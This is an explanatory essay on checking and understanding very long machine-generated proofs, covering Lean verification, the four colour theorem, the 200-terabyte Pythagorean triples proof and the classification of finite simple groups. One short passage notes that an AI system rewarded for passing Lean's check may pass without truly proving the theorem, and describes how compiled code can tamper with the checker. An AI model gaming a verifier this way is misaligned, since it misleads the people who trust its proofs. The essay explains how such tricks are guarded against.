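# Can humans verify or understand very long machine-generated proofs?

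## Formal proof, checking and understanding

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it was about 17 million lines of computer code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean is the software that checks such code, and Mathlib is its library of mathematics. Alpöge could not yet explain all of the proof. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he wrote in a footnote to his announcement that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

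Verifying a proof establishes that it is correct, whether or not anyone grasps its ideas. Someone who understands a proof can give its main ideas, explain why its steps are there and adapt them to other problems. For most of the history of mathematics, the only way to check a proof was to read it, so careful readers gained some understanding as they verified it. Philosophers call a proof surveyable when a competent person can read and check it from start to finish, which nobody can do with a proof of 17 million lines. Whether people can know that such a proof is correct is a separate question from whether they can ever understand it, and the two questions require different evidence.

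### Journal proofs and formal proofs

A proof in a journal is an argument in prose and symbols for readers who already know the field. *Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2023) uses the example of a short proof that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. If n is even, then n = 2k for some integer k, and n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 3k). If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, and n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Either way, the result is twice an integer. The reader has to know already that every integer is even or odd, and has to fill in the algebra.

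Research papers leave out much more. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston described how he learned as a graduate student what counted as a proof. Mathematicians could quote a generally accepted theorem without proving it, and often without having read the papers they cited. Some accepted facts had no written source. When he doubted one, he could ask around until someone produced an argument. He also came across published theorems that specialists knew to be false. In his account, mathematical knowledge exists mainly in a community of people, who are poor at checking formal correctness but good at sensing where an argument is weak.

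Thurston's example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. A serious gap came to light in 1993, and Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to get round it, so the experts had been right about the ideas but unable to judge the details. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked Thurston's essay, replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that he had steered the discussion away from what mattered to them, above all a proof in the written record. *As Thurston Says* contrasts his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians whose work with computers suggests a very different practice.

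Relying on a community creates what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls a trust bottleneck. No researcher can personally check every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

A formal proof is written in a logical language in which a program can check every step, so the reader does not have to. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. Each proof assistant is based on a deductive system, which Avigad (2020), in *Foundations*, calls its formal foundation. This system fixes the language for defining objects and making claims about them, and the permitted ways of proving those claims. Formalisation means translating a statement or a proof into that language.

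Many philosophers hold the "standard view" that an informal proof is correct if and only if it warrants the existence of a formal derivation. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) asks how reading twenty pages of prose can entitle someone to believe that such a derivation exists, when formal derivations can be inordinately long and a single error ruins them. He answers that people gain their confidence by understanding the argument, not by checking it formally. *Accepted proofs* (2023) objects to the standard view on the grounds that nobody has the overview of mathematics needed to claim that every referee's verdict depends on whether a formal derivation exists. If Avigad is right, understanding is part of how mathematicians ordinarily verify proofs. A proof that only machines have read lacks that support, so its credibility has to come from the checking alone.

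### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. The theorem about n² + 3n could look like this in it:

```
import Mathlib

theorem even_example (n : ℤ) : Even (n ^ 2 + 3 * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl | rfl⟩ := Int.even_or_odd' n
  · exact ⟨2 * k ^ 2 + 3 * k, by ring⟩
  · exact ⟨2 * k ^ 2 + 5 * k + 2, by ring⟩
```

The text between the theorem's name and the sign `:=` on the same line is the formal statement: n² + 3n is even for every n in ℤ, the integers. The proof comes after `:=` and uses a library theorem, `Int.even_or_odd'`, to split into the cases where n is even and where n is odd. In each case, the proof gives an integer whose double is n² + 3n and uses `ring` to do the algebra. `ring` is a tactic, a small program that works out steps of an argument.

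Lean uses a correspondence between programming and logic in which a statement is a data type and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Running the tactics builds this object, which is often far longer than the text that produced it. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks each step of the object against the rules of the logic. Even if a tactic contains mistakes or an AI system guessed a line, the kernel should reject any wrong step.

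So the kernel itself has to be correct. A soundness bug is a fault that could make it accept a proof of a false statement, and Lean has had one. The usual protection is to recheck the exported proof with an independent checker, which is a separately written program. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

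A proof also depends on axioms. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when they are grouped into classes by that relation. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. A user can add further axioms, including false ones, or write `sorry` in place of a proof, which Lean then takes as given. If the `sorry` is in an imported file, Lean doesn't flag it beside the theorem that relies on it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's manual, The Lean Language Reference, therefore recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem and its dependencies assume. Any unfinished proof among them appears as `sorryAx`.

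The example takes its fact about even and odd integers from a library called Mathlib. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, puts the library at over two million lines, covering most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate study. People review what goes into it. For checking new theorems, their review of the definitions matters more than their review of the proofs, because the kernel can check a proof but only a reader can confirm that the library's definition of a continuous function is the one mathematicians have in mind. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare using a Mathlib theorem to buying a part off the shelf, in that a user can apply it with confidence without fully understanding its proof because Lean checks that it is applied correctly. Thurston's fellow students relied on the papers they cited in much the same way, but without that guarantee.

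### Four questions about a machine-written formal proof

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which need protection only against mistakes, from malicious ones, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Even without ill will, a system trained with rewards for passing the check may find a way to pass without proving the theorem.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, addressed this problem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on his blog, Xena, eight days before the Riemann announcement. Before calling a theorem proved on the basis of a formal proof, particularly if a machine wrote the code, he suggested asking whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof is valid.

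Buzzard illustrates a mismatch between formal and informal statements with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's Lean definition, named `FermatsLastTheorem`, states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0. The definition still compiles, because compiling it only establishes that the statement is well formed, but a proof of the statement will not compile.

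Someone would probably notice that slip, since every attempt at a proof would stall. A machine told to prove or disprove the statement could refute it in one line, and the refutation would compile. A slip that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone kept a, b and c positive but required n to be a multiple of 4, the result would be a true theorem within reach of Fermat's own methods. The kernel would accept a proof of it, and only someone who read the statement would notice the mistake. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who announce results, adds that anyone can give a complicated formula the name `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and that Lean's syntax is flexible enough to let a user redefine the natural numbers.

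How hard a formal statement is to read depends on what the library already contains. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, and experts had vetted that statement before any proof existed. The Hodge conjecture is a harder case because Mathlib lacks several notions it needs. Buzzard found that a proposed formalisation of the statement alone relied on more than 10,000 lines of further code.

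A library compiles when Lean processes its files without errors. The Lean community's guidelines require that the build include the file with the main theorem, and that the code specify the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib it uses, because both change fast enough to break old code. Compiling a very long proof can also take more memory than a user's computer has. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that Claude took 11 days to produce a formal proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because unknown code can in principle delete a user's files, and he soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he compiled the proof on it.

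A library can compile and still not prove the statement that people have vetted. Its main theorem may look right even though an imported file has changed what the symbols mean. The remedy is to write the statement in a separate file that imports only trusted material, then have a program compare it with the theorem the library proves. Lean's manual describes one such program, `comparator`, which builds the suspect code in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, replays that data through the kernel and checks that the two statements agree. The Lean and Mathlib communities made this comparison for the Riemann hypothesis with two independent tools.

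Validity must be tested separately because code that runs during compilation can tamper with Lean, for instance by adding a theorem that the kernel never checked. The test therefore runs on the exported data, which cannot execute code, and determines whether the proof follows from the axioms by the rules of the logic. For the Riemann proof, the communities used Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers.

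Even after these checks, according to Lean's manual, readers must still trust that the logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that the comparison tool and the sandbox work, and that the trusted statement contains no human error. Independent checkers reduce the risk of a kernel error, but no program can rule out an error in the statement, because no program has access to what the mathematicians meant.

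### What it is to understand a proof

A formal proof can pass all of these tests even if no one understands why the theorem holds. Henri Poincaré remarked in 1908 that most people want to know more than whether each step of a proof is legitimate. They also want to know why the steps come in this order, and they do not feel they have understood the proof as long as the order seems arbitrary. Hamami and Morris pair this remark with a similar passage from 1950 by Bourbaki, the French group of mathematicians.

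Thurston went further and treated understanding as what mathematicians produce. He also stressed that it takes many forms. One can think of a derivative as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, as the best linear approximation near a point, or through the textbook ε-δ definition. The differences between these ways of thinking start to disappear once they are all written as formal definitions, but he remembered having to absorb each one separately.

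Avigad takes understanding to consist of reasoning abilities. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe problems the student can solve and theorems the student can apply. Likewise, understanding a proof means being able to justify its steps and to discover it and others like it. For a long proof, the most important abilities are outlining the argument, naming its key ideas, telling the routine steps from the decisive ones, and adapting the argument to a related problem.

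One of Avigad's examples makes the difference visible. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². This holds in general, and a line of algebra proves it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

The product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares, because (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Anyone can check this identity by multiplying out both sides, but doing so doesn't show where the right-hand side came from. A longer proof uses the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi in which a and b are integers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b², so the norms are exactly the sums of two squares. The theorem follows because the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Both proofs verify the theorem equally well, but a reader of the second can identify the decisive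 step, that norms multiply, and reuse it. With √−2 in place of i, the same reasoning shows that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form.

Hamami and Morris propose more specifically that to understand a proof is to reconstruct its plan. Someone writing a proof starts with the intention to prove the theorem and breaks it into smaller and smaller intentions until only single inferences are left. A reader has to recover this tree of goals and must also be able to reproduce the reasoning that led from each goal to the ones below it. In the proof that n² + 3n is even, the goals are to deal with even n, deal with odd n, and combine the two cases. The reason for dividing the proof this way is that whether n² + 3n is even can depend only on whether n is. A reader who understands this may also notice that n² + 3n = n(n + 3), which gives a shorter proof because one of any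 two integers that differ by 3 must be even.

This account is somewhat harder to apply to machine-written proofs, because a plan has to belong to someone. A proof that comes from a long automated search and still contains the detours of that search may have no plan that a person would find rational, in which case readers would have to supply one.

On a rival view, understanding means grasping an explanation, and skill in handling a proof is at most a sign of it. This view draws on the philosopher Mark Steiner's distinction between proofs that explain their theorems and proofs that do not. The example of the two squares seems to support it. The argument through norms looks better because it gives the reason for the theorem, and the ability to adapt the argument looks like a result of having that reason. Avigad replies that mathematicians also value proofs for their simplicity, generality and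 depth, and do not always describe these qualities in terms of explanation.

The disagreement affects whether people can understand a proof that contains no explanation. If understanding requires an explanation, they cannot, however skilled they become at using the proof, and they would do better to look for another one. If understanding consists of abilities, then learning to outline and reuse the proof would already be a kind of understanding. The two views may be closer than this suggests, since *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs* (Hamami and Morris, 2019) cites the logician John Alan Robinson, who directly linked understanding, explanation and plan. Abilities have the practical advantage that others can test them, for example by asking a mathematician to outline or adapt a proof.

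Formalising a proof can produce understanding, depending on who does the work. Taylor, who has put several of his own papers into Lean, thinks that formalising a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because it requires finding the best statement and the most efficient proof. When he only wants to know quickly whether a theorem is correct, he lets an AI model write the code.

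### Length and conceptual density

A proof can be hard to understand because of its length, the more obvious obstacle, or its conceptual density, which is the number of new concepts that build on one another and so must be learned in order. Either can occur without the other. Avigad notes that programs that settle combinatorial problems by exhaustive logical search now produce proofs terabytes in size. Each step is elementary enough for a student to follow, but the proofs are too long for anyone to follow in full.

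Thurston had the opposite trouble with his own best-known work. He had proved his geometrization theorem for Haken manifolds, a large class of three-dimensional spaces, but could not explain it to other mathematicians. As he put it, "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community." The proof drew on some ten theories, including hyperbolic geometry, which most topologists of the time regarded as an arcane side branch. He sent notes to about 1,200 people, and the typical response was that they were beautiful and that a seminar had just spent three weeks on the details of one section.

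Mathematicians cope with long proofs by dividing them into lemmas that people can read one at a time. Avigad compares the reader to a worker assembling a machine with a few parts on the table and the rest on shelves. A hundred readers can split a thousand such lemmas among themselves. This helps much less with dense proofs, because if the lemmas are about objects that take a month to learn, nobody can read even one without first learning those objects.

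The two obstacles also affect checking in different ways. A longer proof takes more memory and computing time to check, as Buzzard found with the Fermat code, but hardly any more human effort. New concepts make no difference to the kernel, which handles new and old definitions alike. They create a lot of work for people when the formal statement uses them, as it does for the Hodge conjecture, because somebody has to read thousands of lines of definitions to understand what has been checked. Concepts that occur only inside the proof do not add this work. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis uses only concepts already in Mathlib, so the people who certified Alpöge's proof within a day did not need to know any of the ideas in it.

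## The four colour theorem and the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples

Mathematicians and philosophers had been arguing about unreadably long proofs for half a century before Alpöge's announcement. The argument began with the four colour theorem, which Francis Guthrie conjectured in 1852 and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved in 1976 with 1,200 hours of computing. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a stretch of border, not just a corner, always differ, provided each country is in one piece. In 2016, three computer scientists settled a question about Pythagorean triples with a proof of almost 200 terabytes. Both proofs use few new concepts, so their difficulty comes almost entirely from their length.

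### An unavoidable list

The strategy goes back to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a faulty proof in 1879. If some maps need five colours, one with the fewest countries is a minimal counterexample, and four colours suffice for any map with fewer countries. Kempe tried to show that no minimal counterexample can exist. He could assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner of such a map.

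Some country on such a map has at most five neighbours. If the map has N corners, E borders and F countries, counting the outside as a country, then Euler's formula gives N − E + F = 2. Three borders meet at each corner and each border has two ends, so 3N = 2E. The average number of borders per country is therefore

2E/F = 6 − 12/F

which is less than 6. If a country has only two or three neighbours, one can merge it with one of them, colour the smaller map and put the country back in a colour that its neighbours do not use. For four neighbours, Kempe recoloured part of the map. He started from one neighbour, coloured red, say, and took every country he could reach from it through red and green countries only. Swapping red and green throughout this group, now called a Kempe chain, keeps the colouring valid and can free a colour. Five neighbours may require two swaps, and in 1890 Percy Heawood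 pointed out that the first can spoil the second.

Appel and Haken therefore replaced the single country with five neighbours by larger configurations, each a cluster of countries with a ring of countries around it. They drew up a list of configurations and showed that every minimal counterexample must contain at least one of them. They also showed, by computer, that no minimal counterexample can contain any of them, so no minimal counterexample exists.

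Heinrich Heesch's method for producing such a list is called discharging. Each country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k. By Euler's formula, the charges on any map add up to 12. A minimal counterexample has no country with fewer than five neighbours, so only countries with exactly five start with a positive charge. A fixed rule then moves charge between countries. The total is still 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge, and one can list the surroundings in which that can happen.

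In their account of the proof, Appel and Haken give a small example in which every country with five neighbours sends 1/5 of a unit to each neighbour that has seven or more.

- A country with five neighbours starts at 1 and stays positive only if it touches a country with five or six.
- A country with six starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven starts at −1, so it needs contributions from at least six of its seven neighbours, and two of those six must touch each other.
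- A country with eight starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, and countries with more neighbours fall further short.

So every minimal counterexample contains either two touching countries with five neighbours each or a country with five neighbours touching one with six. These two configurations form a complete unavoidable list, but the list does not prove the theorem because neither is reducible, meaning impossible in a minimal counterexample. Appel and Haken changed their discharging rule about 500 times before every configuration on the resulting list was reducible. They had started with a discharging program but gave it up in late 1975 because they could adjust the rule more freely by hand. They analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand.

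The test for whether a configuration is reducible starts by supposing that its interior is replaced by something smaller. The smaller map has a four-colouring, which also colours the ring. The program must show that these ring colours extend to the original interior, perhaps after some Kempe swaps. If this works for every possible colouring of the ring, the configuration is D-reducible, the simplest case. Otherwise the program looks for a particular smaller interior and checks only the ring colourings that fit it. A ring of 14 countries gives about 20 million cases, according to *Formal Proof* (Gonthier, 2008). The final list had 1,482 configurations, none with a ring larger than 14.

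### From rerunning the program to proving it correct

The journal's referees checked the discharging from Appel and Haken's notes and ran their own program to check the reducibility. Appel and Haken thought that a person could check the discharging in a couple of months, and that when a calculation is this routine, checking programs is probably more efficient than checking hand computations. The part done by hand contained several small errors, as Gonthier reports in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, but none was fatal.

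Robertson, Sanders and colleagues published a simpler proof in 1997. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of Appel and Haken's hand analysis. Their proof needed 633 configurations and used computer programs for both parts, and they made the programs available for others to run. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, accepted a longer list of 2,822 configurations so that all of them could pass the simplest reducibility test.

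These proofs still relied on programs written specially for them. Gonthier argues that running such a program again is weak evidence, because a programmer's mistake will produce the same wrong answer each time. A *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) had already proposed to remedy this by using the computer more. The aim should be to run a program once and to prove that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes.

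Georges Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research, carried this out in Coq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. In 2000 he began by proving part of the 1997 code correct. He then had to ask whether he had correctly specified what the code was supposed to do, and he saw no way to settle that without formalising the whole theorem. He finished in 2005. He wrote the reducibility test in Coq's own language and proved once that any configuration that passes it is reducible. The formal proof for each configuration then consists of running the test inside Coq, so an analysis of 20 million cases takes up only a few lines.

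To understand Gonthier's formal statement of the theorem, people need to read only about 30 lines defining maps, regions and adjacency and about 200 lines on the real numbers. Nobody has to review the other 60,000 or so lines for correctness. His first version of the theorem was about abstract combinatorial objects, and a reader would have had to work through some 5,000 lines to confirm that it was about maps. So he also proved the version about regions of the plane. The hardware, the operating system, Coq and a compiler still have to work, but people use and test all of these on many other jobs.

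The reducibility test, which had caused most of the controversy, was the easiest part to formalise and took a few months of part-time work. The graph theory took a few years. Mathematicians usually use pictures to reason about planar maps, but Coq cannot accept a picture as a proof step, so Gonthier had to find a purely combinatorial description of what makes a map planar. As far as he knew, his description was new. He came to see formalisation as a tool that "compels us to understand why a proof works". Casselman (2008) likewise remarks in *About the Cover* that preparing a proof for a computer often makes it clearer to people. Gonthier's work improved understanding of the general theory of planar maps, but it does not explain why the 633 configurations, taken from the earlier proof, suffice.

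### Is the theorem known by experiment?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditionally, he held, a proof is convincing, surveyable and formalisable. No person had surveyed the reducibility calculations or could do so, and mathematicians accepted them because a computer had run a program and reported success. Their belief therefore depended on a fact about the physical world, namely that the computer and the program were reliable. Tymoczko concluded that the proof had a gap, which a well-designed experiment filled. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote him as saying that mathematicians can know the theorem "only a posteriori", meaning from experience. On the usual view, mathematical knowledge is a priori and rests on reasoning alone.

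Tymoczko illustrated the point with Simon, an imaginary mathematician on Mars. Simon is so brilliant that his colleagues come to accept theorems with no argument beyond "Simon says". According to Tymoczko, citing a computer is the same kind of appeal to authority, except that there is good evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability helps people check whether something is a proof but is not part of what makes it one. A long multiplication, for example, is right or wrong before anyone checks it. If Teller is right, computers have given mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. That answers Tymoczko's claim about the concept but not his claim about knowledge, because people could still be relying on experience when they believe that this particular proof is correct.

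Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted that belief in the theorem rests partly on experience but denied that this was new. A calculation, whether by hand or by computer, supports its result only if the method is sound, it is carried out without mistakes, and the reported result is the one obtained. Someone who checks a long proof by hand also relies on their memory of having checked the earlier pages, and usually on other people's word for the theorems it cites. People who never read the proof rely even more on testimony. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, recalls hearing Haken lecture on it at Yale, and believes the theorem without having checked the proof. If relying on memory and testimony makes knowledge empirical, then most mathematicians know most of mathematics empirically, not just the four colour theorem.

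Tyler Burge rejected that consequence in 1998. A long proof gives a person knowledge only if their memory works, but "my memory is reliable" is not one of the proof's premises. Burge held that people are entitled to rely on memory, and on what others tell them, without first collecting evidence that these sources are reliable. He extended this entitlement to computers. On his account, someone can learn the theorem from a printout and still know it a priori.

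The disagreement is over whether the computer's reliability is part of the grounds for believing the theorem or only a background condition. The referees tested that reliability by running a second program. This fits Detlefsen and Luker's view best, though it seems to favour Tymoczko. Referees also redo an author's long calculation when they doubt it, and nobody calls the calculation an experiment for that reason. Computers and people are both fallible, so the need for checking does not set computer proofs apart.

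Swart (1980) regarded all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them, and proposed a category between conjecture and theorem for results whose checking leaves some doubt. This separates doubt about the checking from claims about mathematics itself. The computer scientist Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that extensive calculations suggested the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody took them for a proof. They covered finitely many instances of a statement about infinitely many, whereas Appel and Haken's program covered every case their argument required.

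In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey agree with Burge about Appel and Haken, because Appel and Haken's program automated a kind of reasoning that people do themselves. They do not extend this to large language models, whose internal workings are opaque. But they argue that if an opaque system finds a proof, a separate proof checker that automates human methods of checking can restore a priori knowledge.

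### Two hundred terabytes

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) depended on that separation. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The answer is no. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

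A computer can check a suitable colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Proving that no suitable colouring exists for the first 7,825 is much harder, because the proof has to exclude all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

Heule and colleagues turned the problem into a logical formula with one variable for each number, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple contributes two conditions, called clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of the numbers to be red and the other requires at least one to be blue. They then needed a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying every clause, to show that no such values exist.

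They first simplified the formula. If a number occurs in only one triple, its colour can be chosen last to keep that triple from being all one colour, so they could drop the triple. Repeating this step cut the number of variables from 6,494 to 3,745. They also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs most often, since red and blue are interchangeable.

Next, one program divided the search into exactly a million parts, called cubes, each of which assigns colours to between 12 and 49 of the numbers. The program divided each cube again, making billions of smaller ones, and a second solver worked through these. The choice of which numbers to colour first greatly affects the running time. The team expected the job to take about 300,000 hours of processor time with the standard settings. They tuned the settings by hand and reduced this to 35,000 hours, or about two days on 800 processor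 cores.

A solver is a complicated program, so its answer alone is weak evidence that no colouring exists. Modern solvers also write a proof certificate, which a separate, simpler program can check. The certificate lists clauses to add to the formula. A typical clause might be "3 is blue, or 4 is blue, or 12 is red, or 13 is red". To check it, the program assumes the opposite, that 3 and 4 are red while 12 and 13 are blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then forces 5 to be blue. But 5, 12, 13 is also a triple, since 25 + 144 = 169, and all three of its numbers are now blue. This contradiction shows that the clause follows from the formula, so it can be added. The format also allows clauses that do not follow from the others, such as one fixing the colour of 2,520, as long as adding them cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. The certificate ends with the empty clause, which no colouring can satisfy.

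The checker, drat-trim, had to confirm that the simplifications were legitimate and that each of the million cubes led to a contradiction. Another proof showed that the cubes together covered every possibility. Checking took about 16,000 processor hours, almost half as long as the search. The cube proofs took up nearly 200 terabytes, or 14 after compression, so the team published 68 gigabytes of instructions for splitting the problem. Anyone can use these to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 hours and then check it.

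Gonthier had proved his reducibility test correct, so Coq could accept its results without a record of every case. Heule and colleagues did not prove anything about their solver and instead kept such a record, which meant that people had to trust the program that checked it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a checker that was formally proved correct and then run on a regenerated proof. The proof was converted from 175 terabytes into a more detailed version of 389 terabytes, and checking the million cubes took 2,608 days of processor time. The checker never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory because it used lazy evaluation, which produces each piece of data only when it is needed. The result still assumed that the logical formula correctly expressed the problem. Heule and colleagues had produced the formula with a 19-line program, short enough for a person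 to check.

### What there is to understand

A person who has learned discharging and Kempe chains can outline the proof of the four colour theorem, tell the decisive steps from the routine ones and apply the argument elsewhere. Robertson and colleagues used their proof to develop a method for colouring a map of n countries in roughly n² steps, and researchers have since reduced this to roughly n log n. Avigad measures understanding by such abilities, and by that standard people understand a good deal of this proof.

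Mathematicians do not know why a finite list of reducible configurations should exist. Appel and Haken found theirs partly by following warning signs that Heesch had noticed in configurations that resisted reduction, though nobody had proved that the signs were reliable. The individual entries seem to have no special importance, since lists of 633, 1,482 and 2,822 all work. A map constructed by Edward Moore partly explains why the calculation is so long. Its smallest reducible configuration has a ring of 12 countries, so any list must include a configuration with a ring at least that large. The map does not explain why the theorem is true. In 1998 Robin Thomas, one of the four mathematicians behind the 1997 proof, described the result as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

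The Pythagorean proof offers less insight. People can understand the translation into logic, the splitting into cases and the certificate, and can apply them to other colouring problems. But these belong to a general method, and Heule and colleagues call the part specific to this theorem "a giant heap of random information".

They found one clue to why the limit is 7,825. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, about 2,304 other numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, while 625 and 7,800 are always blue. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², 7,825 would have to be blue. But 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so it would also have to be red. Anyone can follow this argument and see exactly where the colouring fails. But it depends on those four numbers having forced colours, and the only known reason they do is the computer search.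 If understanding requires an explanation, this argument explains only the last step.

Someone may still find a short proof of either theorem. Appel and Haken mention several proposed proofs of moderate length for theirs, but none had survived expert scrutiny when they wrote. Heule and colleagues ask whether their case analysis might be the best proof there is. They conjecture that a limit like 7,825 exists for any number of colours, and say each limit may be provable only by enormous case analysis. The proofs might then grow so fast with the number of colours that the general conjecture would be true but unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics.

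## The classification of finite simple groups and other theories built with missing parts

Long before machines wrote proofs, mathematicians had assembled one that none of them could check alone. Group theorists declared the classification of finite simple groups complete in 1981, but an important part of the proof was missing for more than twenty years. The proof runs to between 10,000 and 15,000 journal pages. It is tiny compared with the Pythagorean certificate but much harder to read, because most of its pages assume years of training.

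### The theorem and the size of its proof

A group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of a shape, in which any two operations combine to give another in the set and each has an inverse that undoes it. Some finite groups break up into smaller ones. Turning a clock hand by whole hours gives a group of 12 rotations, which breaks up into groups with 2, 2 and 3 elements, much as 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The five rotations of a regular pentagon and the 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron form groups that do not break up, which mathematicians call simple. Formally, a subgroup N is normal if gng⁻¹ lies in N for every n in N and every g in the group. A simple group has exactly two normal subgroups, itself and the one that contains only the identity, the operation that changes nothing.

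Simple groups are therefore to finite groups roughly what primes are to whole numbers, although the same simple groups can often fit together in more than one way. The classification states that every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group of prime order, like the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of corners
- an alternating group, which consists of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps
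- a group of Lie type, which is roughly a group of matrices whose entries come from a finite number system
- one of 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family

The online magazine Plus counts 18 infinite families in all. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

Like the proof of the four colour theorem, this proof starts from a minimal counterexample, here the smallest simple group missing from the list. Any simple group inside it is smaller and so is already on the list. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of elements. Such a group must contain an involution, a non-identity element that gives the identity when combined with itself. Testa (2026) notes in *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* that involutions play a major role in the rest of the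 proof. The elements that commute with a given involution form a smaller group, and group theorists used what they knew about that group to identify the whole group or reach a contradiction. The proof is long because there are so many possibilities for the smaller group.

The philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell examine the classification of finite simple groups in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2023). More than a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof. Daniel Gorenstein, who had drawn up a 16-step plan for the project in 1971 and probably knew the proof better than anyone, could not say exactly which papers belonged to it. He estimated that it took up 300 to 500 papers and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. By 1994 he and two colleagues had raised the page estimate to between 10,000 and 15,000.

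Even some reviewers and referees did not fully follow the papers. Paul Fong, who reviewed a 260-page instalment published in 1970, wrote that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". When an interviewer asked Gorenstein about a paper by John Walter that he had been unable to follow, he replied that the referee couldn't follow it either. The historian Alma Steingart, on whose work Habgood-Coote and Tanswell draw, concludes that group theorists came to judge proofs partly by personal trust and reputation. Thurston described mathematicians in general as relying on each other in this way, but few had done so for a proof this long.

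### The quasithin gap

Gorenstein dated the completion of the proof to February 1981, when many of the papers were still preprints. One case, the quasithin groups, had no complete proof even in preprint. Roughly speaking, these groups resemble small groups of Lie type over number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Geoffrey Mason had written a long manuscript on the case but never finished or published it. The specialists knew about the case and counted it as done, although according to Habgood-Coote and Tanswell they had only a faulty proof sketch.

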